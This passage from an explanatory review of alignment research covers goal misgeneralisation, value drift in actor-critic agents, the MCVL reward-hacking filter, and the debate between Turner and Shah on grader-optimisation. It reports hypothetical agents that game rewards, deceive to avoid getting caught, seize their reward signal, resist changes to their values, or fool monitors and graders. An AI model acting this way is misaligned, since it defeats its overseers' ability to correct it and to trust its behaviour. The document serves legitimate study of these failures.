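A planner that chose every action by its predicted rewards and the critic's score would have no separate tendency to move right. It would pass through the permeable wall only if it predicted a reward or a higher score on the other side. But if its critic scored the wall highest regardless of the coin, it could still run past the coin to the wall. Consulting the critic would close the gap between critic and actor, but not the one between reward and critic. A learned reward predictor might recognise the coin, but it would have trained on the same ambiguous levels.

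Many planners also use a policy network to decide which actions to examine, and this could bring the habit back. AlphaZero, MuZero's predecessor, searches with the game's actual rules instead of a learned world model. It examines the move with the highest sum of its average value so far and an exploration bonus:

c × P × √(total visits) / (1 + visits to this move)

Here P is the probability the policy network gives the move, and c is a constant. Suppose P is 0.999 for moving right and 0.001 for turning back, and the first 50 simulations all went right. The bonus is then 0.139c for moving right and 0.007c for turning back. An untried move starts with a value of 0, so the search will not try turning back unless the average value of moving right is below about −0.13c. In CoinRun, where no reward is negative, even a correct critic might never score the move that leads back to the coin, because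 the search might never try it.

Removing this influence has its own risks. *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) found that MuZero's world model could not accurately evaluate policies very different from the one that collected its data. The policy network kept the search in areas where the model was more accurate.

*Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* (Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues, 2023) found that AlphaZero's policy and critic often contradict each other. In noughts and crosses, the agent played perfectly with search, but in some positions its policy network picked the winning move while its critic predicted a loss. The critic's errors were largest in positions the agent had rarely or never visited. AlphaZero's training objective penalises policy errors and critic errors separately but doesn't require the two to agree.

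The policy network played considerably worse without search, according to *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023). Good play by the whole agent can therefore hide faults in both networks.

Grupen and colleagues propose a remedy that sometimes chooses training moves by looking one step ahead with the critic, and that adds rotated or reflected positions to the training data when the critic scores them inconsistently. It reduced disagreement by up to 76 per cent and the critic's average error by up to 55 per cent. Their measure of disagreement isn't zero even for perfect networks, because it converts the critic's scores into probabilities that never reach 0 or 1. The disagreements also look like ordinary errors, and there is no sign that the two networks favour different goals.

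A robot experiment suggests that consulting a critic can help when an actor meets unfamiliar objects. *DREAMSTEER* (Cui, Arnaud and colleagues, 2026) had a pretrained policy propose five short action sequences and added eight simple movements. A world model predicted the results, and a separate value model picked the best. Success with unfamiliar objects rose from 19 to 53 of 80 attempts. Choosing at random from the same candidates failed, so the value model's ranking mattered. But the policy and the value model had been trained separately, so they were less likely to share a proxy than an actor and critic trained on the same CoinRun levels.

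No published experiment appears to have repeated the CoinRun actor and critic test on a model-based agent. *AnyGoal* (2026) is related because it tests world models on new goals in familiar environments. A model trained on pushing a block did badly at a task that needed only familiar two-dimensional movement. The benchmark tests the models' predictions and their use in planning, but not whether a critic and planner favour different goals.

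*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that, in agents that propose their own targets and plan how to reach them, a better evaluator would reduce goal misgeneralisation by rejecting bad targets. This should help with unreachable targets, but the CoinRun wall is easy to reach, so a feasibility check would not reject it.

### More varied training levels

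The simplest remedy is to include training levels where pursuing the proxy does not achieve the goal. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2 per cent of training levels, the agent missed it far less often. A reader of jbkjr and Langosco's post put the reduction at about two thirds. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a separate paper that reproduced the original failure, found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20 per cent of each training level was enough for the agent to learn to find coins anywhere.

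Other tasks need more variety in training. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find cheese in the top-right corner of a maze. It kept heading for the corner unless the cheese could appear anywhere in quite a large region during training.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why a few informative levels may not be enough. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and the goal and proxy conflict in 1 per cent of levels. An agent that follows the proxy perfectly loses at most 0.01 on average, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best return may produce this agent. In the extreme case, where two goals lead to the same best behaviour throughout training, *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that even training that guarantees competence may produce an agent with the wrong goal.

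In two of the three tasks Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested, ordinary training failed until about 10 per cent of levels distinguished the goal from the proxy. In the third, 1 per cent was enough. They then changed the training to favour levels with high regret, which is the best possible return minus the agent's return. An agent that goes to an empty corner when it could have reached the cheese has high regret on that level, so training repeats the level more often.

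In the task where the cheese was usually in the corner, every regret-based method tested worked when 1 per cent of levels were informative. The strongest version worked on all three tasks even when only one level in 100,000 was informative, but it needed a program to calculate the best possible return for each level. In a game with keys and chests, a version that estimated the best possible return from the agent's own attempts did worse than ordinary training. The agent rarely achieved a high return by chance in the informative levels, so the method underestimated its regret there.

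Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward is correct in the informative levels and that training can include them. If no such level appears, a method that only repeats existing levels cannot help, but a method that edits levels might create one.

### Several reward hypotheses and outside feedback

Another approach is to look for goals that fit the rewards seen so far. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) let a *CoinRun* agent explore 50 levels with moved coins, without giving it rewards. Their algorithm compared images from these levels with those from training and produced two possible reward functions, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. One version of the agent maximised the average of the two. For another version, a person could compare an example image for each reward function and choose the intended one, which was then used to train the agent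 on the new levels. The researchers tested the agents on 50,000 levels.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Random rightward moves | 55.50% |
| Ordinary training | 59.13% |
| Average of the two reward functions | 65.42% |
| Reward function chosen by a person | 71.70% |

The ordinary agent did only slightly better than random rightward movement, so its success rate is weak evidence of whether it was seeking the coin. The final agent sometimes turned back for a coin it had passed, which is better evidence that it had learned the intended goal. It still missed the coin in more than a quarter of levels. The algorithm is proprietary, so outsiders can't easily check the result.

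In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) used the language model GPT-4 to distinguish the cheese from its location in the maze task. When shown examples of the agent's behaviour, GPT-4 recognised in 80 per cent of queries that the two were confounded. They then had GPT-4 compare pairs of routes through mazes with cheese in varied places, and trained a reward model on its preferences. The agent finished its training in the original mazes with this new reward.

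The method improved results for seven sizes of the region where the cheese could appear and matched ordinary training for three. It gave no benefit when the cheese was always in the same corner. The reward model may have learned to penalise going to an empty corner, but the agent never encountered one in those mazes.

An agent could also ask for help. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested a CoinRun agent that could hand control to an expert when it was uncertain which action to take. This improved results, but the agent mostly asked for help at the end wall, after it had passed the coin. Asking at random times worked better, probably because some of the help came earlier.

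### Looking for the goal inside the network

Trinh and colleagues suspected that their agent had no internal representation of the coin. They trained two programs to decide when to call the expert. The one that received the screen as input called the expert in 11.4 per cent of steps with a coin and in none without one. The one that received only the agent's internal features called the expert in 6.1 per cent of steps with a coin and 13.4 per cent without, and seemed to be responding to ledges instead. If the CoinRun agent's shared network had also discarded information about the coin, neither its actor nor its critic could have responded to it.

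The maze agent, by contrast, had information about the cheese, but this information did not reliably control its movements. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examined one of the networks trained by Langosco and colleagues and found internal channels that track the cheese, even though the agent sometimes ignores it and goes to the corner. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network* found channels near the output that indicate which way to go. When the cheese was outside its usual area, these channels often still indicated the route to the corner.

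Such faults would be easier to find in a policy that people can read. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) trained a policy as a decision tree, and the tree's rules showed before testing that the policy had not learned the general goal. But the agent got stuck when the goal or the obstacles moved. By Langosco and colleagues' definition, this looks more like a loss of skill than skilled pursuit of another goal.

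In the largest recent study, *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find coloured shapes in mazes, then had each agent choose between objects in 276 different pairs. They fitted one score per object to some of an agent's choices. For about 90 per cent of the remaining pairs, these scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. The agents' preferences were therefore fairly consistent even in situations that training had not covered.

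Shape usually mattered more than colour. In an earlier test by Langosco and colleagues, an agent trained to find a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 per cent of the time, so the preferred feature seems to depend on the details of the task. Brown and Young used only PPO and measured only which objects the agents reached, so their results don't show whether the critics shared the actors' preferences.

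## How an agent's values change as it keeps learning

Brown and Young found fairly consistent preferences in maze agents that had finished training, but an agent that keeps learning may come to favour different things. Value drift is any change over time in what an agent's critic or actor favours while the reward function stays the same.

Training is meant to produce much of this change. When the coffee robot's estimate for the desk rises from 2 towards 6.2, its critic is drifting towards the true values. But the true values depend on the reward function, which may not match what the designers want, as in the earlier example where the robot's sensor accepts a cup of cold water.

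| Change in the robot's critic | Compared with the reward | Compared with the designers' intention |
|---|---|---|
| The desk's value rises from 2 towards 6.2 | Closer | Closer |
| The value of delivering cold water rises to 10 | Closer | Further away |
| Standing in the kitchen gains value for no good reason | Further away | Further away |
| The value of delivering cold water fades again | Further away | Closer |

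In the second row, further learning makes the critic more accurate but the robot less useful. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes describes learning from reward as sculpting the agent's desires. If the sculpting goes on too long, the agent learns to exploit flaws in its reward function, but if it stops too soon, the agent keeps mistaken goals that later rewards would have corrected. Byrnes does not offer a solution to this problem.

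### Byrnes's five mechanisms

In *My AGI Threat Model*, Byrnes gives five overlapping reasons why a critic may not converge on the sum of future rewards. He argues from thought experiments and human behaviour, not from measurements of trained agents.

Any history of rewards is compatible with many different sets of values. An agent that loses points whenever someone catches it lying could learn to avoid lying or only to avoid getting caught. Both fit the agent's rewards equally well until a lie goes unnoticed. The agent then loses no points, so the next update raises the critic's estimate for undetected lies. The agent could also learn to value the reward signal itself, which fits every possible history of rewards.

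The learning algorithm can also credit the wrong cause. Byrnes gives the example of the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, who felt butterflies in her stomach on a date and thought she had found true love, but was coming down with flu. When a reward is higher than expected, the algorithm in effect infers a cause and raises the value of that cause. By default, the agent has no motive to check this inference, because its motives come from these updates.

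Conflicting desires are a third source of drift. Byrnes, for example, likes the idea of eating candy and also the idea of staying healthy. When he isn't hungry, he can give the desire for health a permanent advantage by throwing out the candy and setting up a system to keep himself from buying more. Similarly, designers might carefully balance an agent's motives, but one motive might shut out the rest, and the designers might be unable to predict which. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), one of Byrnes's main worries is still a version of this problem, in which an agent's desires about future outcomes eventually override its desires to be honest and helpful. He nevertheless thinks a useful agent needs both kinds of desire.

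A goal can also change because the concepts in it change. Suppose an agent's goal is to do what its programmer wants, and its world model treats the programmer as a single rational decision-maker. Later it learns that people's wishes contradict each other and depend on context, and that their brains are made of neurons. The goal then no longer has a clear meaning. Byrnes calls this an ontological crisis and warns that it could happen late. An agent might be scrupulously helpful for seven years, then read a philosophy book, adopt the view that everything is conscious, and stop valuing human lives above those of ants.

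Byrnes argues in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* that people may underestimate how hard it is for an agent to extend a learned concept to new cases. Someone who asks whether a strange future would count as "human flourishing" is consulting their own sense of good and bad, so the concept seems to extend easily. An agent that had learned the concept only as a bundle of associations could not consult that sense. A commenter replied that language models such as Claude Opus already reason well about fairly unfamiliar moral cases. Byrnes had anticipated a similar objection. He thinks most such cases are not truly unfamiliar, because the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it.

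The fifth mechanism is the agent's interference with its own training. People do this when they leave their phone across the room so that they won't be tempted to check Facebook, changing their future rewards to protect a present goal. An agent that understands how it learns could protect its goals in the same way, which would stop its critic from changing even when the change would correct an error.

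Byrnes later wrote that an agent might protect its desires by avoiding situations that would change them, as he avoids cigarettes so as not to become addicted, or by breaking into its own software and altering its learning rate. He expects most agents with long-term goals to resist changes to their desires by default. For example, a man leading a years-long campaign for nuclear disarmament would refuse a drug that made him content with the world as it is. But Byrnes does not think resistance is inevitable, because people welcome some changes in what they want. Designers would want an agent to resist such changes if its current values are good.

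### Will deployed agents keep learning?

These mechanisms matter most if the critic keeps learning after deployment, which Byrnes called unavoidable in 2021. He argued that an agent has to pick up new ideas in conversation and remember them, so its world model must keep changing. Its critic must then learn when each new idea is useful and learn to value new subgoals, as in his microscope example.

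Demski found this implausible. He pointed out that reinforcement learning had begun as a method for learning during use but had become mostly a method for training beforehand. Because of GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, many researchers had come to believe that enough varied training produces a system that can learn from its input without changing its weights. Demski thought that such a system could learn an idea this way during a conversation, and that an added memory could preserve the idea afterwards. He found the points about the critic more interesting, but thought new architectures might deal with them too.

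Byrnes acknowledged that many reasonable people agreed with Demski and that it was hard to be sure. He still doubted that larger versions of GPT could do what people want from human-level AI without something like continual weight updates.

By 2025 he still thought the world model must keep learning, but he now considered switching off the critic's updates, at least in some situations. He argued that forming habits requires new desires but planning with foresight doesn't, so the agent might lose only a modest amount of ability. This weakens his original case for a critic that never stops changing.

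Language models in 2026 do not fit his picture well. In *[Advanced Intro to AI Alignment] 2. What Values May an AI Learn?* (January 2026), Simon Skade notes that they have no separate actor, world model and critic. PPO may train a critic alongside a language model, but the model doesn't use it when generating an answer. Even if a developer kept updating the model's weights during use, a drifting critic would affect the model's behaviour only through those updates.

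Freezing an agent's weights limits value drift less than it seems to. If Demski is right that a network can learn from its input, the way it applies its goals could change during a long task without any weight updates. Retraining between versions can produce the same drift as continual learning, though developers can then test each version before releasing it.

### What a critic may learn from human ratings

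Skade uses a simplified chatbot to work out what a critic might come to value. The actor proposes a reply, the world model predicts how the user will respond, and the critic scores the reply. If the score is high, the chatbot sends the reply; otherwise, the actor tries again. A person rates the replies on how harmless, helpful and honest they are, and these ratings are the reward. The critic is trained from scratch and can read the world model's internal activity, including its representations of what is true and what the user thinks.

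At first the critic may respond to something crude, such as a prediction that the user will say "great" or "amazing". With more training it can combine more complicated signals. Skade expects what the critic learns to depend on how well a pattern predicts the reward and how easily a neural network can represent it.

Training a chatbot on user ratings should favour telling users what they already think over honesty. The world model probably already compares each proposed reply with its own beliefs, since mismatches help it predict complaints, and it probably also compares the reply with the user's beliefs. The critic could learn to lower the score for either kind of mismatch, and the two rules are about equally simple. Suppose the chatbot and the user disagree about five facts in every hundred. On the other 95, both rules predict the same rating. On those five, the user may rate an honest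 reply badly and a false one well, in which case only the comparison with the user's beliefs predicts the rating correctly.

This is the same kind of drift as in the cold-water example. As the critic gets better at predicting the reward, it becomes a worse guide to what the designers wanted. With further drift, an accurate critic might favour seizing the reward signal itself. Skade suggests, among other remedies, instilling good values early and stopping the critic's training before it learns to value reward directly. Byrnes doubts that early stopping would work in general. He thinks an agent would probably learn "don't get caught being misleading" before "don't be misleading", because getting caught immediately affects how the other person behaves. If so, there may be no early stage at which the critic's values are good.

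Skade's account is a prediction rather than an experimental result, and he warns that a real critic might learn something much messier than either pattern. The frozen critic that marked down long answers gives his account some support, since it too had learned a pattern its designers did not want.

A commenter on Skade's post questioned whether concepts shared by people and AI systems would make the critic's values more predictable, arguing that such sharing mostly concerns the world model. The world model learns from rich data, and the structure of the world constrains what it can learn, whereas the critic learns from a single number at a time. The critic has to build its values out of the world model's concepts, but those concepts do not determine which things it values. Another commenter replied that these numbers can convey a lot over the course of training if they come from a capable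 judge applying detailed criteria.

Skade also expects language models' values to depend less on a process like this, because the models are first trained on human text. He thinks this early training probably explains much of their good behaviour, but that its influence may fade as reinforcement learning takes up more of their training.

### When a self-model takes over from the critic

In an exchange with Byrnes, a reader argued that an agent's beliefs about its own goals might come to steer it more than its critic does. The critic is a fairly crude estimator, while the world model can reason about abstract plans. Suppose the agent considers what its goals are, and its world model predicts that they are X. Plans made with X in mind turn out well, so the critic learns to score this kind of reflection highly. The world model then starts to estimate how well each plan serves X. If these estimates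 predict reward better than the critic's own, the critic learns to output them instead. The agent is then optimising X, a belief in its world model that matches the reward in familiar situations but may not elsewhere.

Byrnes replied that a belief about one's goals doesn't motivate a person unless the critic assigns value to it. Someone could declare that their utility is the share of the world's shirts with an odd number of buttons, but see no point in increasing it. Byrnes also argued that rewards keep correcting the critic. For example, a jazz lover who becomes depressed puts on a record, doesn't enjoy it, and soon stops trying. The reader accepted that such corrections ruled out one version of the argument, in which the critic keeps rewarding productive thinking regardless of its goal.

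This reply assumes that the agent keeps learning. If designers freeze the critic, or if the agent avoids experiences that would correct the critic, the agent's mistaken belief about its goals could last. Continued updates expose the agent to drift, but they also protect it from this failure.

*LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default* makes a related argument about language models. When a stranger asks for five dollars, a person may wonder what to do the next time, and the hundred times after that. A capable model might go further and reason about how its values would apply if it ran the world. It would then be applying those values to situations far from anything in its training, and might reach conclusions that its developers never saw.

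### A filter on what the agent learns

If an agent can predict how an experience will change its behaviour, it can decide whether to learn from it. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, built such a filter for cases where the reward is faulty. The method, MCVL, begins with a set of experiences in which the agent did not exploit the fault. It trains a critic and a reward model on them, and then handles each new transition (a state, an action, a reward and the next state) as follows:

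1. If the reward is close to what the reward model predicted, the agent stores the transition and learns as usual.
2. Otherwise, the program makes two copies of the agent and trains both for the same number of updates, typically 5,000 in the grid worlds. One copy learns from the new transition and the other does not.
3. It runs both copies' policies from the same starting states and scores them with the agent's current estimates, which stay frozen during the comparison.
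4. If the copy that learned from the transition scores at least as well as the other, the agent stores the transition. If it scores worse, the agent discards the transition and starts the episode again.

The score combines the reward model's predictions for the first steps (usually 30 in the grid worlds) with the critic's estimate for all later steps. TD-MPC2's planner uses a score of the same form.

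In one of these worlds, the agent should push a box upwards, but a faulty tile gives a reward of +5, and the quickest way to keep collecting it is to push the box down. The copy of the agent that learns from the +5 starts doing this. The agent's current estimates do not include the bonus, so they give this copy a lower score, and the agent rejects the transition. When Opryshko and colleagues moved the +5 to the top, where it did not conflict with the task, the agent accepted every transition and learned the best policy.

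They tested the method on four grid worlds and three simulated robots:

| Task | Intended behaviour | Source of false reward |
|---|---|---|
| Box Moving | Push the box up | A tile that gives +5 |
| Absent Supervisor | Reach the goal without using a forbidden shortcut | The shortcut costs nothing when the supervisor is away, which is half the time |
| Tomato Watering | Water the tomatoes | A bucket that makes every tomato look watered |
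| Rocks and Diamonds | Collect diamonds, not rocks | A switch that changes the reward for rocks from −1 to +10 |
| Reacher | Move an arm to a target | +50 for holding the arm in a certain spot for 15 steps |
| Ant | Walk forward | A bonus for hitting the ground hard at speed |
| HalfCheetah | Run forward | A bonus for running with the front end close to the ground |

Agents trained the ordinary way learned to exploit the false rewards. In all seven cases, each run ten times, MCVL performed about as well on the intended task as an agent trained on the correct reward. It made training on the robots 1.8 to 4.2 times slower. In Tomato Watering, it worked only because the researchers supplied a world model that was unaffected by the bucket.

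The two long forecasts were essential. Opryshko and colleagues also tried comparing the policy before and after a single update, but this did not reliably prevent exploitation. The policy changed only after the critic had begun to score the new behaviour highly, and by then the reward model scored it highly too. Checking each small update can therefore miss gradual drift, because the standard of comparison drifts along with the behaviour.

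Penalising departures from a trusted policy would be a simpler safeguard, but it often cannot separate improvement from exploitation. In all ten runs of Rocks and Diamonds, no penalty strength ranked the intended behaviour above both the trusted policy and the exploit.

MCVL also has a guarantee that holds when the agent's estimates for both copies are within ε of the return its designers intend. Accepting a transition then lowers that return by at most 2ε compared with leaving it out, and the filter never rejects a transition that would have raised it by more than 2ε. The guarantee covers one transition at a time, so small losses could add up. It also depends heavily on the reward model's accuracy. With γ = 0.95 and 30 steps, ε can be as large as 15.7 times the reward model's largest error plus 0.21 times the critic's.

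### Preserving early mistakes

One objection is that the filter uses old values to evaluate new evidence. Suppose the coffee robot has a tap beside the desk and has learned from a faulty sensor that delivering cold water is worth 10, compared with 6.2 for fetching coffee. The designers repair the sensor, and the next cup of water earns −10. A copy of the robot that learns from this switches to coffee, while a copy that ignores it keeps delivering water. Under the old estimates, coffee is worth 6.2 and water 10, so the robot discards this correction and every later one like it.

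Opryshko and colleagues acknowledge that a poor initial estimate can entrench bad preferences. They mention CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which an agent learned to collect boosts instead of following the track. If the reward model had already learned to assign high reward to collecting boosts, the filter would not prevent this behavior.

The experiments avoid this problem because they start from clean data. The grid-world data came from safe versions of the environments without the exploit. The robot data came from random movements, which rarely triggered the false reward. In Box Moving, 300 training steps on clean data were enough to prevent exploitation in every run, even though most of these agents had not yet learned the best policy. Without this training, MCVL did no better than an ordinary agent.

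Changes in what the agent sees can also make the filter less reliable. In Absent Supervisor, raising the number of supervisors from one to ten changed only the agent's input, but detection became less consistent because the reward model made wrong predictions.

MCVL is in effect a deliberate version of Byrnes's fifth mechanism, in which an agent blocks changes to its own values. It is useful when designers trust the agent's early values more than its later rewards, but if the early values are flawed, it would obstruct the designers' attempts to fix them.

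### Fixing the reward

A simpler safeguard is to freeze the reward model after its initial training and let everything else keep learning. Opryshko and colleagues tested this by removing the filter and continuing to train the critic and actor on the frozen model's predictions. Performance matched that of training on the correct reward in five of the seven tasks, but it collapsed in Absent Supervisor, where nine of the ten runs did worse than the worst run with the correct reward. In one run with the Ant robot, the actor exploited errors in the frozen model, and its predicted return rose far above anything achievable while the robot's real performance collapsed.

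LeCun's Intrinsic Cost, by contrast, is hard-wired. According to Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*, it can include a cost for violating hard-coded constraints on behaviour. Keeping it fixed prevents one kind of drift, in which a learned reward gradually incorporates any false bonuses the agent finds. It also rules out the most direct form of self-manipulation, provided the agent cannot alter the module.

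A critic that predicts future rewards still has to change when the actor does, because the true values depend on the actor's behaviour as well as on the reward function. In slides for an April 2022 talk, LeCun also gives the trainable critic the job of implementing subgoals, which it could hardly do if it never learned new ones. So an ambiguous reward history, wrongly assigned credit and conflicting desires can all affect the critic while the Intrinsic Cost stays the same.

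Even a fixed module can reward different things at different times. For example, if it includes curiosity, the experiences it rewards will change as the agent learns and new things become familiar. According to passages quoted in *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, another module, the configurator, can also adjust the Intrinsic Cost to suit the situation.

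A fixed module also has to read a world model whose internal representations keep changing. One commenter on Byrnes's critique proposed slowing these changes. The model's most abstract concepts might change very little over five years, which would let the cost module, other safeguards and people's understanding of the system keep up. That would limit ontological crises but give up much of the continual learning that Byrnes considers essential.

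Byrnes suggests blocking only some updates, and thinks human compassion may work this way. In his simplified account, the brain has a learned detector for other people, which updates only when the senses provide direct evidence that someone is present. At other times the detector keeps operating but does not learn, so people can care about an absent friend without gradually learning that betraying the friend has no bad consequences. With an ordinary reward based on visible behaviour, an agent would learn that breaking a rule has no bad consequences each time it did so unnoticed.

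## Whether an actor should maximise a critic at all

Byrnes suggests blocking some of a critic's updates, which would deliberately leave the critic inexact. But the two failures that the commenter named in 2023 are failures only if designers want the critic to match the true values and the actor to maximise the critic's score. Byrnes doubts the first aim, and Turner rejects much of the second.

### Byrnes's dilemma about exact critics

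Suppose the coffee robot comes to understand its own hardware well enough to write any number up to 1,000 into the memory cell that holds its reward. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1,000 at every step is worth 1,000/(1 − 0.9) = 10,000, while fetching coffee is worth 6.2. A critic that predicts reward perfectly will score the plan to overwrite the cell at about 10,000, and an actor that maximises this score will carry out the plan. The robot would then have a reason to stop anyone who might reset the cell.

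In Byrnes's dilemma, an exact critic favours a plan to seize the reward signal. A less accurate critic might give that plan a low score, but it has a reward-to-critic gap, so the designers can no longer work out the agent's aims from its reward function.

The first half of the dilemma depends on what counts as the reward. If the reward is the number in the cell, the robot should seize the cell. If it is the number that the original reward function would give to the outcome, seizing the cell earns nothing, because nobody gets any coffee. An exact critic for this second kind of reward would assign the plan a low value. However, critics normally learn from the numbers they receive, so to build this one, the designers would have to protect a copy of the reward function and apply it to imagined outcomes. LeCun's fixed Intrinsic Cost is roughly such a copy. It would remove the incentive to tamper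 with the cell, but the robot would still have an incentive to find outcomes that the copy scores incorrectly.

The second half treats all inexact critics alike. A critic could be exact except that it always scores tampering at −100. We could predict what it would score highly, and its one error would be desirable because it would discourage the actor from tampering.

Byrnes proposes that updates to the critic should no longer be judged by whether they improve its reward predictions. He calls an update good if it brings the critic's ranking of plans closer to what the designers intend, and bad if it moves the ranking further away. He would block an update that raises the score of "I will secretly hack into my own reward system", even though it makes the critic more accurate. This defines the goal, but someone still has to recognise the bad updates.

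For that, Byrnes hopes to read and shape the agent's motives directly. An interpretability system (a tool for reading a network's internal activity) could inspect the agent's thoughts and feed its findings into the reward. The reward could then penalise a plan to deceive someone before the agent acted on it. Byrnes believes that rewards based only on outward behaviour always lead to badly misaligned human-level AI, but he also expects many schemes for rewarding thoughts to fail. One risk is that the agent learns to fool the interpretability system too.

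One reader compared an exact critic with a person who pursues only the satisfaction of their needs. People often take up a goal because it meets a need, such as a need for purpose, and then come to care about the goal for its own sake. The reader concluded that perfect reward prediction is not desirable, but warned that an agent may commit early to a bad goal, and that one that never commits may adopt any goal later. Byrnes largely agreed. He noted that many adults try to take care of their children and many do not, so he doesn't regard a human-like process as a strong reason to expect success.

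Another commenter would still prefer a perfect critic, combined with a robust reward. The advantage is that only the reward would be left to get right. But it would have to be robust against every plan the agent could carry out, including tampering, because an exact critic would reproduce any flaw in the reward.

### Turner's case against grader-optimisation

Turner's 2022 argument concerns an actor that proposes plans and a grader that evaluates them. He calls the actor a grader-optimiser if it mainly or only tries to maximise the grader's output. He avoided the word "critic" because he does not object to using a critic to train an actor. His argument therefore doesn't automatically apply to DreamerV3, whose actor chooses actions without using the critic. It applies more naturally to TD-MPC2, whose planner uses the critic's score in every decision.

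Picking the best of a few options does not make someone a grader-optimiser. In Turner's example, a man thinks of five ways to spend the day with his brother and chooses the one that sounds the most fun. He would be a grader-optimiser if his only goal in life were to find the plan that he would rate as the most fun. The grader also need not physically exist. An actor could optimise for the rating that Albert Einstein would give a plan after thinking about it, and could look for plans that would have fooled him.

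The argument has three premises:

1. Training succeeds, so the actor's only aim is a high evaluation.
2. Any grader that people can build gives some bad plan a higher score than every good plan.
3. The actor can carry out such a plan and is clever enough to find it.

The actor will then choose a bad plan even though training worked as intended. Turner illustrates this with a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. If she makes him care only about her evaluation of his work, he behaves well at first. Later he realises she has a crush on the gym teacher and would rate his day higher if he spent it near the gym. As he gets cleverer, he might find that scribbling certain symbols on a blackboard while tilting his head makes his model of her return a rating of 10 million instead of the usual 8 or 9.

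Most of the disagreement is about the second premise. Turner is about 95 per cent confident that nobody will train a grader that is secure against an actor of similar intelligence, and about 90 per cent confident even if the grader is somewhat smarter than the actor. He thinks simple goals are no safer than complicated ones, because a clever enough actor could also fool a grader that evaluates something as simple as planting flowers.

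Byrnes has cited a 2022 experiment in which researchers trained a program to beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program, using less than 14 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo. The attacking program did not play Go well, but it won over 97 per cent of its games by getting KataGo to blunder. This supports the second premise for a fixed judge, since KataGo did not learn during the attack, but it is weaker evidence about a judge that its designers keep repairing.

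The third premise fails when the actor has few options. Turner accepts that the problem is mild for an agent with only a handful of actions. A grader that approves only one exact plan also cannot be exploited, but the resulting agent would do only what its designers could already have specified.

### An agent that values diamonds

Turner's alternative is to make the agent care about the intended goal itself. In the parable, the mother could make her son value hard work instead of her opinion of it. Turner imagines this boy's first day at school, when his friends are talking about a video game and he predicts that the conversation will leave him daydreaming in maths. This bothers him because he cares about working hard, so he finds an excuse and leaves. The boy has judged a situation and made a plan without searching for the plan he would rate most highly.

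This story draws on shard theory, in which values are learned influences on decisions, each active in certain situations. The boy's values therefore affect which plans he considers as well as which one he chooses.

Turner's main example is an AI that is supposed to make diamonds. He compares a fanatic who loves pink diamonds with one who loves white diamonds. Their aims differ slightly, but he expects superintelligent versions of both to make diamonds. He does not expect this of a superintelligent AI that wants a grader to predict that its plans will produce many diamonds. He considers a high evaluation a different kind of goal from diamonds, so he finds it misleading to treat it as a slightly inaccurate version of the same goal.

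Turner accepts that an agent with its own values can be deceived. Other people could fool it, and it could also fool itself. For example, a taste for luxury might lead it to justify a golden laptop as a way to stimulate the economy, a reason that would satisfy its altruism. But he expects a reflective agent to avoid lines of thought likely to mislead it, whereas a grader-optimiser would look for them. He also concedes that the choice of values matters, writing that "if you give value-child bad values, he will kill you."

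### Shah's reply

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, accepts that a grader-optimiser may fool its grader, but argues that instilling values raises the same problem in another form. Any AI that achieves difficult things must choose its plans very selectively, and information from people about what is good has to shape that choice. If this goes slightly wrong, the AI will choose plans that are excellent by some other standard.

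The process goes wrong for a grader-optimiser when a plan fools the grader, and for Turner's kind of agent when the agent acquires the wrong values. The mother might raise a boy who values challenges that require hard work, and who enrols in harder and harder courses and gets worse and worse grades. Similarly, trainers might reward an AI for producing a picture of diamonds that they mistook for real ones. Or they might reward it for thinking "this will make pretty, transparent rocks" when that thought did lead to diamonds, and the AI might later fill the universe with clear quartz.

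Shah goes further and concludes from these cases that anyone who can build Turner's agent safely could also build a safe grader-optimiser. To instil the right values, trainers must judge the AI's plans accurately, or they will reward the wrong ones. Trainers who can do this already have a robust grader.

Shah himself calls this argument loose. He allows that a judge who is right 80 per cent of the time might be good enough for instilling values, while a grader-optimiser might need one that is right more than 99 per cent of the time. If so, Turner's design would have a large practical advantage. Turner believes something like this. He thinks an agent's values can be somewhat wrong without disaster, because no part of the agent is searching for their weak points. Shah replies that the danger is a mistaken value, such as a liking for pictures of diamonds, rather than a slightly incomplete love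 of diamonds. The mistaken value would steer the whole agent's planning just as effectively as the right one.

Shah also thinks Turner makes graders look weaker than they need to be. Suppose an AI proposes to make a certain DNA sequence and release it in a pond. A grader that receives only this plan lacks information about the sequence's purpose that an agent judging its own plan would have, but designers could supply it by giving the grader all the reasoning behind the plan. The grader could also reject any plan that makes the AI much smarter without improving the grader to match. An agent with its own values would need similar caution before changing itself, as would people who could edit their own brains, because they might ruin themselves.

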